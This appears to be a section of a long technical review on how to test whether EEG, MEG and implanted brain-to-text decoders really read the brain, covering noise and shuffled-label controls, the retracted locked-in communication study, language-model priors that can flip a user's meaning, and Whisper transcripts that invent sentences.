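Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, blame the recordings. EEG changes from day to day as attention drifts and electrodes shift, and ZuCo's readers did not reread the same sentences in later sessions, so a model can't learn which parts of the signal stay the same. The researchers built a new dataset, COFETT, from two people selected with an attention test after five days of meditation training. Over eight days, the participants read short Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them word by word, repeating some sentences four times and others sixteen.

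The researchers first tested eight models on ZuCo with EEG and with noise, and found no statistically significant difference between the two. For COFETT, they had each model produce a vector from the EEG instead of text, and measured its correlation with a vector that a language model had computed from the sentence. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight models, multiplied by 100.

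| Model | ZuCo, EEG | ZuCo, noise | COFETT, EEG | COFETT, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBART (Wang and Ji's decoder) | 5.98 | 5.96 | 14.92 | 5.96 |
| T5 | 7.21 | 6.31 | 16.88 | 6.31 |
| EEG-Conformer | 1.97 | 1.44 | 9.13 | 1.44 |
| EEGPT | 7.04 | 6.51 | 17.13 | 6.51 |

On COFETT the models appear to do far better with EEG than with noise, but the noise scores match ZuCo's to the second decimal, including those for the other four models. The paper doesn't explain why. Separate runs should have produced different scores, since ZuCo's sentences are in English and COFETT's are in Chinese. Even a rerun on the same data with fresh random numbers would usually change the second decimal. Most likely, someone copied ZuCo's noise scores into the COFETT column, either by mistake or because they assumed noise would score the same on every dataset.

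A second table, comparing COFETT with a version in which new sentences replace the repeated ones, raises the same question. Its noise rows again match ZuCo's, this time on BLEU and word error rate as well. On real EEG, all eight models' BLEU-1 scores for the version without repetitions are within 0.02 points of their ZuCo scores. This would make sense if that version were actually ZuCo, but the paper describes it as a modified COFETT.

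The missing baseline matters because noise might score higher on COFETT than on ZuCo. A model that receives only noise can still learn the average vector of its training sentences and produce it every time. COFETT's test sentences also appear in its training data, and the ones repeated sixteen times come from only two subject categories. Their average could resemble each of them more closely than the average of ZuCo's film reviews and biographies resembles a ZuCo sentence. The noise score on COFETT might be 6 or 14, and measuring it would require a new run.

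The paper also includes an analysis that doesn't use noise. It measures how similar two EEG recordings are when the same person recalls the same sentence on different days, and when the person recalls different sentences. The average similarity was 18.3% for the same sentence and 17.7% for different ones. Between the two participants, it was 14.3% for the same sentence and 14.8% for different ones. Any trace of the sentence in the recordings is therefore faint. Yang and colleagues add that COFETT tests whether a model can match new recordings to repeated sentences, which is easier than writing out a sentence that wasn't in its training data.

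### A high score for one sentence

A decoder can get a good BLEU score by writing the same text for everyone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Wang and Ji's decoder without teacher forcing in *Escaping the BLEU Trap* and found that it wrote an identical sentence for every recording. They compared it with GLIM, a 2025 decoder, and their own decoder, SemKey.

| Decoder | BLEU-1 | Correct sentence identified among 24 | Content words recovered |
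|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's | 11.90 | 4.17% | 2.04% |
| GLIM | 7.84 | 10.74% | 1.24% |
| SemKey | 8.98 | 16.24% | 2.71% |

In the identification test, software picked which of 24 sentences, one of them correct, was closest in meaning to the decoder's output. Guessing would be right 4.17% of the time. The decoder with the best BLEU-1 score did no better than guessing, because it produced the same sentence for every recording. Wang and colleagues call this the BLEU trap. Some researchers make the problem worse by also scoring output against paraphrases of the correct sentence. These paraphrases often begin with "The movie" or "He was", as GLIM's sentences do, and using them raised GLIM's BLEU-1 from 7.84 to 26.3.

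SemKey first uses the EEG to predict a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and how surprising its words are. It puts these predictions into a written prompt, and the language model then uses the EEG vectors as it writes each word. When Wang and colleagues replaced the EEG with noise, SemKey produced strings such as "W. W. W." and its identification rate fell to chance. When they mixed in 25%, 50% and 75% noise, the rate fell to 16.1%, 11.1% and 7.2%.

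SemKey's output clearly depends on its input. But the researchers trained the model on EEG and used noise only when testing it. Yang and colleagues warn that failure on noise is weak evidence, because a network may fail on any input unlike its training data. A decoder that had learned only to recognise who was reading might produce the same gibberish. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues could train a second SemKey on noise, as Jo and colleagues did with their models.

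Much of SemKey's success may come from predicting broad categories. Its two topic labels, film reviews and factual biographies, match the two kinds of text in ZuCo, and it predicts the right one 83.5% of the time. A decoder using only that prediction would choose correctly about 7% of the time (0.835 ÷ 12) if half of the 24 candidates came from each kind. When Wang and colleagues removed the prompt containing all four predictions, identification fell from 16.2% to 9.9%.

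In one of the paper's examples, the correct sentence was about Aldous Huxley, a British writer who emigrated to the United States. SemKey wrote about Nicola Carvinsky, an American "politician, actress, producer, and writer". The output was biographical, like the correct sentence, and included the occupation "writer", but got little else right. Someone trying to say the sentence about Huxley would not have got the message across.

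### What the noise has to preserve

Noise can also score well when its duration helps identify the answer. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced recordings of the brain's magnetic fields (MEG) with noise of the same duration, and the decoder still ranked the correct answer first 66.3% of the time. Longer passages produce longer recordings, so the decoder could use duration as a clue. The score fell almost to chance when the researchers made every recording the same length and kept anything heard in training out of the test.

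The decoder passed this stricter test with real MEG. Given three seconds of MEG, it identified which of 1,464 audio clips a listener had been hearing 44% of the time. This is strong evidence that MEG carries information about heard speech, though hearing a clip is very different from composing a message.

Timing can leak in less obvious ways. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) examines a widely used method that cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word and decodes all the windows in a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. By lining up the shared part, a network can work out how long each word lasted, which helps identify words such as "the" that are shorter than most.

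They tested the method on the 50 commonest words in one person's recordings, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| What the decoder received | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, windows decoded together | 22.3% |
| One continuous stretch of noise, cut at the same points | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| Separate noise for each word | 5.8% |
| Real MEG, each window decoded alone | 9.5% |

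If Jayalath and Parker Jones had used only separate noise for each word, they would have compared 22.3% with 5.8% and concluded that the decoder was reading the brain. Continuous noise kept the overlap between windows and showed that timing could explain nearly the whole result. A noise control therefore has to preserve the recording's length, its breaks, any overlap and everything else except the brain activity.

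The same concern applies to SemKey. Wang and colleagues padded each EEG recording to ten seconds, so the decoder could infer from the amount of padding how long the reader had taken and roughly how long the sentence was. If their noise filled the padding too, it removed this clue along with the brain signal.

Decoding each word alone removed the shortcut and made the decoder more useful. Jayalath and Parker Jones combined five recordings of each word with a language model and got a word error rate of 36.6% on 100 sentences of the kind a patient might need. However, the vocabulary had only 92 words, and the decoder received the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. This information came from the recorded speech the person was listening to, and there is no such recording for a sentence that someone is only thinking.

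### Other ways to break the link

Researchers can also keep the brain recordings and break their connection with the text. Each control tests a different rival explanation.

| Control | What researchers do | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in training and testing | Replace every recording with random numbers | The text and the experiment's structure are enough to earn the score |
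| Noise in testing only | Give random numbers to a decoder trained on brain data | The decoder's output doesn't depend on its input |
| Mismatched trials | Give the decoder a real recording of a different sentence | Any realistic recording would do |
| Shuffled labels | Pair recordings with the wrong answers, then repeat the whole analysis | The analysis finds a pattern in anything |
| No brain data | Let the language model write alone | Fluent text resembles the correct answer by chance |
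| Random scores | Let random numbers choose among the language model's proposals | The language model and the search produce the match |

Mismatched trials avoid the problem of unfamiliar input because the decoder still receives real brain data, but the swapped sentences must be similar in length and topic. If a researcher swaps a short film review with a long biography, a decoder that recognises only length or topic will seem to recognise the sentence. For SemKey, a fair test would swap recordings of the same person reading two biographies of similar length in the same session.

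To estimate how likely a decoder's score is by chance, a researcher shuffles the labels m times, repeats the analysis each time, and counts how many shuffles (k) score at least as well as the real data. The probability of scoring that well by chance is about (k + 1) ÷ (m + 1). If none of 99 shuffles does as well, the probability is about 1%.

In a 2023 study, Tang and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan three people as they listened to stories. Their decoder, like the one Antonello and colleagues examined, used brain data to choose among a language model's proposals. According to Yang and colleagues, performance fell to chance when Tang and colleagues replaced the brain-based ratings of those proposals with random numbers.

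This is a fairer test than feeding noise to SemKey, because the language model never receives unusual input. It still proposes sensible English, and only the choice among its proposals becomes random. Tang and colleagues also erased the text the decoder had written so far. The decoder's performance dropped briefly and then recovered, which shows that it could pick up the story again from the brain data without the earlier words. The output conveyed the gist of a story but not its wording.

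*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to EEG. The decoder extracts keywords from the recording, and a language model builds a sentence around them. The researchers compared these keywords with random ones and with the correct ones, and concluded that the gains came from the EEG. But random keywords may not fit together, which alone would make it harder for a language model to use them. Keywords decoded from another sentence's EEG would be a stricter control.

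### Yes and no from completely locked-in patients

People in a complete locked-in state have lost all muscle control, including the eye movements that other paralysed people use to communicate. Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* to have decoded yes and no answers from four such patients. They used near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood, and reported that the answers were correct more than 70% of the time. They hoped this could be a first step towards the "abolition of complete locked-in states".

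No language model was involved, so fluent guessing could not explain the result. Martin Spüler, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen, where senior author Niels Birbaumer was a professor, found a different problem in the data, which he described in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He shuffled the yes and no labels at random ten times and applied the original statistical test each time. The test found a significant difference between "yes" and "no" all ten times, even though the shuffled labels were meaningless.

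The fault lay in the order of averaging. Chaudhary and colleagues had averaged over trials and sessions first, then used a t test, which compares a difference with the variation around it. The only variation left was between the 20 measurement channels. All the channels were on the same head and gave similar readings, so if blood oxygen happened to be higher during the "yes" trials, nearly all of them showed it. The test treated this as 20 separate confirmations. If n channels correlate with each other by ρ, the test underestimates the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, by a factor of

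√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)]

For 20 channels and an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the factor is about 13, so an ordinary fluctuation looks like overwhelming evidence. When Spüler averaged over channels first and then used the variation between sessions, he found no significant difference for any patient.

Spüler also trained a program to tell "yes" from "no" in the published recordings. It was right 49.4% of the time and did not beat chance on any of 42 days. He could not repeat the original method exactly because the paper left out some details, and the public data did not include every session. His analysis does not explain the reported 70%. It also can't show whether the patients were trying to answer, because a "yes" would be unreadable if either the decoder failed or the patient did not respond. Spüler pointed out that the patients' EEG rhythms had slowed, which might mean that their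 thinking was impaired.

Spüler had reported his concerns in April 2018, and two official investigations followed. The University of Tübingen found selective use of data, missing data, undisclosed data and scripts, and possible errors from incorrect analysis, according to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*. The German Research Foundation (DFG) found misconduct by both Birbaumer and Chaudhary. They had claimed to film all the examinations but had not, and they had left out much of the data without making this clear, according to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three, but did not rule on whether the method worked.

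The journal's editors published an *Expression of Concern* (2019) in October 2019. In December they retracted both the paper, in *Retraction* (2019), and the authors' reply to Spüler, in PLOS Biology's *Retraction* (2019). Birbaumer told Scientific American that he stood by the studies, and he took the DFG to court. The DFG (2022) announced a settlement under which his sanctions would end on 1 January 2023. Both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures properly, and the court made no finding about the misconduct itself.

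Birbaumer's next claim came from a different method. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, from 2022, describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who had two electrode arrays implanted in his motor cortex. He learned to raise or lower the firing of his neurons while listening to feedback, which let him choose letters one at a time. The study is better evidence that communication is possible in this state, because random selections would rarely spell a phrase. But it involved one patient with implants, and it doesn't support the claim that light shone through the skull can reveal a yes or a no.

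## How much the language model adds in implanted speech decoders

Electrodes inside the skull record a much stronger speech signal than an EEG cap. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). From one second of activity, a simple classifier with no language model identified which of 50 words she was trying to say with 94% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. The same method scored below 12% on electrodes in Broca's area, so the 94% can't come from something all the electrodes shared, such as the timing of the task.

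A noise control would add little to a result like that. It is harder to tell how much of a finished sentence comes from the brain and how much from the language model.

### From neurons to a sentence

Willett and colleagues' system worked in stages, and many later implants follow a similar plan:

1. Electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, and software summarises it in short slices of time.
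2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network gives a probability for each of 39 phonemes (the sounds of English), for the silence between words, and for a "blank" that means no new sound.
3. A search program looks for the sentence that best fits both these probabilities and a language model. Theirs was a trigram model with 125,000 words, which estimates how likely each word is after the two before it.
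4. In some newer systems, a large language model then rescores the best few candidates.
5. The winning sentence appears on a screen, or a synthetic voice speaks it.

In simplified form, the search gives each candidate sentence a score:

score = log P(signal | sentence) + α × log P(sentence)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, except for the weight α, which developers choose. When α is 0, the system ignores the language model, and when α is 1, it gives the language model's prior full weight.

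Researchers usually judge a speech decoder's output by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. Every error counts the same, however much it changes the meaning.

### Decoding the same signal with and without help

Without the language model, Willett and colleagues' neural network got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If those errors were randomly distributed, about 48% of three-phoneme words would contain at least one. The complete system got 23.8% of words wrong, so the language model probably corrected about half of the words with errors. The researchers concluded that good performance was "not overly reliant" on the language model. That is a fair description of the signal, but much of the text would have been hard to read without the language model.

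The woman also used a version limited to 50 words. The network did slightly worse on phonemes, getting 21.4% wrong, yet the word error rate fell to 9.1%. When the researchers decoded the same recordings with larger vocabularies, most of this advantage remained up to about 100 words, but it was gone by about 1,000. The low error rate therefore depended heavily on restricting the words the system could choose from.

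The cleanest way to measure the language model's contribution is to remove it and decode the same recordings again, which is called an *ablation*. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a 2021 implant in which a language model cut the median word error rate by 35 percentage points. *From Neurons to Conversation* gives the rate with the language model as 25.6% for a 50-word vocabulary, which implies about 61% without it.

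*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) compares a Mandarin decoder's accuracy with and without a language model. The participant, a woman being monitored for epilepsy, read sentences aloud with electrodes on the surface of her brain. The decoder got 61.5% of characters right from neural activity alone and 73.1% with a 3-gram language model. Mandarin decoders need this help because many characters sound identical. The syllable *jiā*, even with its tone specified, can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "add" and "good".

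| System | What changed | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 implant, 50 words | Added a language model | about 61% of words | 25.6% | 58% |
| Willett and colleagues, 125,000 words | Improved the language model | 23.8% of words | 17.4% | 27% |
| Qian and colleagues | Added a 3-gram model | 38.5% of characters | 26.9% | 30% |

Qian and colleagues report a significant gain from adding the language model, but its size is uncertain. The 99% confidence intervals run from 50.0% to 73.1% without the model and from 61.5% to 80.8% with it. The overlap doesn't rule out a real gain, because both figures come from the same recordings.

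The best recent systems make far fewer errors. A 2024 implant had a word error rate of 2.5% on sentences that the user was asked to say, according to a review by He, Siok and Wang (2026), *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Card and colleagues (2026) reported 99.2% of words correct, which is an error rate of 0.8%. Both figures describe complete systems, so they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the decoder and how much from its language models.

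Better recordings also lower the error rate. Willett and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of electrodes would cut it by 43%, a larger reduction than they got by improving the language model. Extra electrodes should help with any sentence, while a better language model mostly helps with sentences that resemble its training text.

### Priors that an ablation can miss

Removing the language model does not always remove the prior. The decoder in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) has no external language model, but its network learned from recordings of English sentences, so it could have absorbed some English spelling patterns. It got 23.80% of characters wrong, mostly because it put word boundaries in the wrong places.

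A 2020 system in He and colleagues' review reached a word error rate of about 3% for its best participant without an external language model. The test used new recordings of the same 50 sentences the network had trained on. Picking one sentence out of 50 takes less than 6 bits of information, so the network could produce a whole sentence perfectly after recognising only a small part of it.

The review also lists a 2026 decoder built around an audio language model. Its word error rate is 15.67%, or 10.22% when the outputs of several copies are combined. Researchers can't measure what the language model adds to a design like this by switching it off, because nothing else turns the signal into words. They would have to vary the sentences instead and check whether errors rise as the sentences become less predictable.

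*Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) turns brain activity into sound without decoding text. This avoids a language model that might override the neural evidence, but listeners have to work out unclear words themselves. In a 2019 experiment that He and colleagues describe, listeners transcribed speech synthesised from brain activity by choosing from a list of possible words. For one participant's speech, the listeners' median word error rate was 31% with a 25-word list and 53% with a 50-word list. A synthetic voice that listeners understand well with a short list may be much harder to follow in open conversation.

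### The errors an average hides

Suppose a woman with an implant tries to say, "Please tell Maud I can't take the new tablets tonight." Each of these outputs has one wrong word out of ten, so each has a word error rate of 10%:

| Output | What the listener understands |
|---|---|
| Please tell Maud I can't take **a** new tablets tonight | The right message, with an obvious slip |
| Please tell **Mum** I can't take the new tablets tonight | The right message, for the wrong person |
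| Please tell Maud I **can** take the new tablets tonight | The opposite of what she meant |

The first error is the least harmful and the easiest to notice. A language model tends to remove such errors because "a new tablets" is improbable English. The other two errors are not improbable in this way, so the model doesn't tend to remove them, and it may cause them.

Suppose the brain signal favours "can't" by 3 to 1, while the language model gives the sentence with "can" ten times the probability. With the language model's weight, α, at 1, "can" wins by 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. With α at 0.5, the language model's ratio shrinks to the square root of 10, about 3.2 to 1, and the two words are almost level. With α at 0.25, "can't" wins by about 1.7 to 1. But lowering α would also let through more errors like "a new tablets".

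Developers normally choose α to minimise the average error on a set of practice sentences. If most of those sentences are ordinary, the chosen α will be too high for a surprising one. Willett and colleagues tested their system on sentences from recorded telephone conversations. This is a sensible test for everyday speech, but it provides little evidence about how the system handles a rare name or an unexpected refusal. Yang and colleagues similarly note that a decoder must sometimes keep a word its language model rates as unlikely in order to convey names, negations and unusual expressions.

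The balance between signal and prior also varies within a sentence. In Jayalath and Parker Jones's non-invasive decoder, neural evidence helped most with verbs, while the language model contributed strongly to function words such as "the". Relying on the language model is useful for most function words, but a wrong guess about "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The language model helped most at half weight, and the best weight fell as the researchers combined more recordings of each word. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* also found that an intermediate weight worked best, though it tested only two poems.

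A decoder with a very low error rate can still make serious mistakes. At 99.2% accuracy, it gets one word in 125 wrong. If a person used a negative word once in every 125 words, a decoder could get every negation wrong and still score 99.2%. Nothing suggests that Card and colleagues' system does this, but the score alone could not rule it out.

Measured accuracy also depends on the unit scored. When Qian and colleagues' participant used her decoded speech to control a robotic arm, 78.3% of characters were correct but only 54.0% of commands were. Each command had one to three characters, and any wrong character made the whole command wrong.

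*From Neurons to Conversation* recommends that researchers report errors by their consequences and measure how much the language model contributed. A direct test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in a name or a negation, and ask the user to say each version equally often. A decoder that relies on its language model's expectations would do well on the likelier version and badly on the other. Researchers could also group ordinary test sentences by the probability the language model assigns them and report the error rate for each group.

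### When the decoder knows the question

Context strengthens a prior by narrowing down what the person might say. In Moses and colleagues' 2019 experiment, which used a decoded question to help predict the answer, there were nine questions and 24 possible answers. The system combined its uncertainty about the question with the answers that each question allowed:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | question) × P(question | brain activity)

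The sum runs over all nine questions. For each question, its own answers had equal probability and all other answers had zero probability. The best accuracy was 61% for answers (chance was 7%) and 76% for questions (chance was 20%).

The 7% comes from randomly sampled utterances, so it is too low a baseline for a decoder that has context. Someone who knew each question and guessed among its permitted answers would be right about 17% of the time if the nine questions were equally common. A decoder has to beat this *input-only baseline*, the score a mediator can reach from context alone, to show that the brain signal adds something, and an accuracy of 61% is well above it.

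The zero probabilities cause a different problem. If the system assigns a probability of 1 to the question "How is your room currently?", the user can say "cold" or "fine" but not "tomorrow", however clear the signal. This did not matter in the experiment, because participants chose from the permitted answers on a screen. But a patient could not ignore the question and report chest pain. Giving every possible answer at least a small probability would let the system decode an unexpected answer if the signal were strong enough.

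A tester could check whether a user can still override the context by borrowing the different-cue trial from facilitated communication. The user would hear one question while the decoder received another. If the user heard a question about the room and said "cold", but the decoder received one about timing and produced "today", the answer would have come from the context.

### Copilots that infer a goal

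Some systems predict what the user is trying to do as well as what the user might say. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one that helps people move a cursor or a robotic arm. It reads EEG without an implant, but it raises the same question about who is in control. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, the copilot made healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at reaching targets with a cursor, and a paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed participant also had a 93% success rate on a robotic arm task that they could not complete without the copilot.

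A copilot that did everything itself could also raise the success rate, so the tester has to give the user a goal that the copilot doesn't know. In the arm task described in the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), a camera located four blocks and four target crosses, and the researchers told the participant which block to put where, and in what order. The arm picked up or put down a block automatically whenever it came within 2.54 cm of a block or target. That rule didn't depend on the instructions, so the participant had to steer the arm to the right place. The researchers then counted how many actions had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the actual sequence into the prompted one, the same kind of count used in word error rate.

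If blocks landed on crosses at random, all four would be in the right place once in 24 attempts. The paralysed participant did only seven trials of this task, and no number of successes out of seven gives 93%, so that figure probably means that 26 of 28 blocks ended up on the correct crosses. Participants could also correct mistakes during a trial. In a simpler task, which involved moving one block to one target, a trial ended as soon as the participant put a block down anywhere. The same participant succeeded in 10 of 32 of these trials with the copilot and in none without it, so the copilot made the task possible but did not reliably produce the intended result.

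The researchers also checked that the signal wasn't coming from the participants' eyes. People tend to look where they want a cursor to go, and eye movements disturb EEG. In one training task, an instruction such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so its position did not indicate the correct movement. A network trained on this task should learn to ignore gaze, and the researchers could not reliably recover the target's position from the features it had learned.

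Participants still gave up some control. Because the arm acted automatically at close range, they could not pause directly over a block without picking it up. An earlier version, which also used the direction of movement, once took the wrong block. The experiment shows that participants could carry out an assigned goal with help, but it doesn't test whether the copilot would let them pursue an unusual goal of their own, such as pushing a block aside.

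### Heard speech, stray sound and private thoughts

A decoder can also respond to real brain activity that the user never meant as a message. The motor areas that help produce speech are also active when people listen to it. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) tested whether listening could trigger a speech decoder. Five people with epilepsy, who had temporary electrodes over these areas, said the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti" and watched and heard a woman say them. The researchers trained a decoder only on brain recordings from speaking and resting, then ran it on those from listening.

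| Decoder trained on | False speech while listening | False speech while resting between sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken syllables | 36.57% | 23.34% |
| Spoken syllables, after adjusting to each task's resting activity | 21.14% | 7.50% |
| Silently mouthed syllables | 27.71% | 24.51% |
| Silently mouthed syllables, after the same adjustment | 16.00% | 5.84% |

The 36.57% overstates the effect of hearing speech, because the decoder also produced many false syllables when nobody was speaking. Some of the recordings came from different days, and the signals may have drifted in between. With the decoder trained on spoken syllables, listening added 13 to 14 percentage points both before and after the adjustment. These figures are averages across people, whose individual rates during listening ranged from 4.29% to 92.86% before the adjustment.

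A second classifier told speaking, listening and resting apart about 91% of the time, compared with about 68% by chance. Schippers and colleagues suggest first checking whether the user is speaking or listening, and decoding words only during speech. Their participants could all talk, and the decoder processed isolated syllables at known times, so the rates may differ for paralysed people using whole sentences.

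A person's voice can contaminate a brain recording by vibrating the electrodes and cables, which produces small voltages that follow the sound. A decoder that used these voltages would work partly as a microphone, and would fail for someone who can't speak. The risk is greatest in studies where people talk aloud. Schippers and colleagues tested their recordings for this contamination and found none.

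A simpler check is to decode silent speech. When the woman in Willett and colleagues' study mouthed words without making a sound, the word error rate was 24.7%, compared with 23.8% when she used her voice, so sound in the brain recording can't explain the result. Qian and colleagues' real-time test did rely on the audio recording to detect when each syllable began. A person who makes no sound would need a version that detects the start of speech from brain activity.

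Inner speech is the most private source of unintended output. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with implants and found that imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. These findings contradict the argument Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) made in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* that motor areas were unlikely to encode private thoughts.

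The system decoded sentences in real time when participants deliberately imagined them, with word error rates of 14% to 33% for a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% for a 125,000-word vocabulary. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the system could pick up words that people had not chosen to send. They asked two participants to count shapes of one colour on a screen, without mentioning inner speech.

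An ordinary language model would have spoiled this test, because it gives "three" a high probability after "one, two". The researchers replaced it with a model that allowed only numbers and predicted each one independently of its neighbours. The decoded numbers still rose during the counting, but not when the researchers ran the same analysis on imagined sentences. The number-only model could not have caused this rise, because it did not favour any order.

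Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. When they asked people to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They did not publish the phrases, because they could not tell whether these matched what anyone had been thinking. That decision seems right, because a stronger language model could turn the same gibberish into a fluent sentence, and readers might take it for someone's private thought.

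The researchers tested two safeguards. For people who use attempted speech, they trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This worked because attempted speech has an additional pattern of activity that seems to reflect the intention to move. The training blocked inner speech without making attempted speech harder to decode, but they tested it only on saved recordings. For people who use inner speech, the decoder stays locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In real-time tests with one woman, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had used the keyword (confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%). All-day use would create far more opportunities for a false unlocking than a short test does.

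### Showing doubt and taking words back

A decoder with a strong prior should at least indicate when its output is a guess. *From Neurons to Conversation* proposes keeping three parts of the system separate: the evidence from the brain, the prior from language and context, and the rule for whether to output a word, wait or stay silent. Uncertain words would stay open to revision until more evidence arrived.

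Confidence scores need to be *calibrated*, so that about 80% of the words a system marks as 80% certain are correct. But even a calibrated score can hide a conflict between the brain signal and the language model's prior. In the tablets example, a display that showed only "can, 77%" would look fairly reassuring, although the brain signal favoured "can't". If the system kept the signal and the prior separate, it could warn that they disagreed and offer both versions.

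Sankaran and colleagues suggest that users correct errors by choosing from a list of likely alternatives, spelling the word, or repeating it so that the system can combine the attempts. Repetition is slow when the language model's prior is strong. The woman answering the carer's questions would have to say "can't" three times to overcome the prior, and more times if the same decoder fault affected every attempt.

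They also recommend a separate signal for commands such as confirming a message, correcting it or switching the decoder off. A decoder that misreads "can't" might also misread "no". An attempted hand movement would work as the signal, because the same implant can distinguish it from attempted speech. So would an eye or foot movement, if the user can still make one.

The benefit of a veto depends on how often the user notices errors and how reliably the veto signal works. Suppose 5% of sentences come out wrong, the user notices 90% of these, and the veto works 98% of the time. About 0.6% of all sentences would then be wrong and still get through. If the user noticed only half of the errors, the figure would be about 2.6%. The studies of writing assistants found that approval is a weak check on small distortions, so researchers need to measure the share of errors that users notice. With the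 user's agreement, they could secretly replace some decoded sentences with altered ones, including some with lost negations or swapped names, and count how many the user rejects.

Confirmation also takes time. In Willett and colleagues' study, the woman saw words appear as she tried to speak and pressed a button when she had finished, so she had a natural moment to check them. A system that speaks each word immediately has no such pause, and Sankaran and colleagues note that the user may have to correct it with another sentence. As a compromise, a system could hold back for confirmation only the sentences whose leading candidates differ in a name, a number or a negation, and speak the rest at once.

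### Can a strong prior give the user more control?

Sankaran and colleagues argue that a language model does not necessarily take control away from the user. They take control to mean being able to produce the message one intends. A decoder without a language model makes many errors, which the user didn't choose either. If a language model brings the output closer to what the user was trying to say, removing it for the sake of authenticity would leave them less able to communicate.

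The ablations support this argument for ordinary sentences. Without its language model, the 2021 implant would have got more than half of its user's words wrong. But an average improvement doesn't mean every message benefits. The woman who means "can't" has less control with the language model than without it, even if it helps her with the next twenty sentences. The argument therefore also needs evidence from unlikely sentences, which the paired sentences described above would supply.

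A better prior can sometimes resolve the conflict. If the woman often talks about Maud, adding the name to her personal language model makes "Mum" less likely to replace it. *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends that users be able to inspect, correct and delete what such a system stores about them. Personalisation helps less when she changes her mind, because a model of what she usually says will assign a lower probability to her new view.

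Sankaran and colleagues defend language models that work like autocorrect, improving the system's reading of words the user has tried to say. They are more cautious about autocomplete, which could make communication much faster but adds predicted words that the user has not yet attempted. A tester could tell the two apart by cutting off the brain recording before the last few words of a sentence and decoding what is left. If the missing words still appear, the language model supplied them.

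An adjustable completion setting would let users decide how much accuracy to trade for speed in each situation. Someone chatting with a friend might welcome a completed sentence that is close enough to what they meant. The same person giving evidence in court could turn completion off and accept a slower conversation.

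## Checking transcripts and summaries against their source

When a person speaks into a microphone or writes a letter, a tester can compare the recording or letter with what the mediator produced. Someone speaking through an implant usually leaves no such record. The comparison is simplest for a transcript, which should contain every word the person spoke and no others.

### Sentences nobody said

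Whisper is OpenAI's freely available speech recognition software. One part analyses the sound, and another, which works like a language model, writes the text. When a recording contains little or no speech, the second part still writes a fluent sentence, based on patterns it learned in training, as Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts of 13,140 short recordings from AphasiaBank. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a comparison group. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers ran Whisper more than once on the recordings and reviewed the transcripts by hand wherever the runs differed. For about 1% of the recordings, Whisper produced phrases or sentences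 that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer. The true rate may be higher than 1%, because the reviewers would have missed any sentence that Whisper invented in the same words every time.

An invented sentence in a transcript can fit its surroundings well. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports that four of 16 transcribed conversations contained an invented sentence. In an interview where a woman described her mother's death, Whisper added a sentence that ended, in translation, "My wife, whom I loved so much."

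A mistake like this barely changes the word error rate. In a 2,000-word interview, seven invented words would raise it by 0.35 percentage points. The rate is undefined for a recording without speech, because calculating it means dividing by the number of words spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts any text that Whisper writes for such a recording as an invention.

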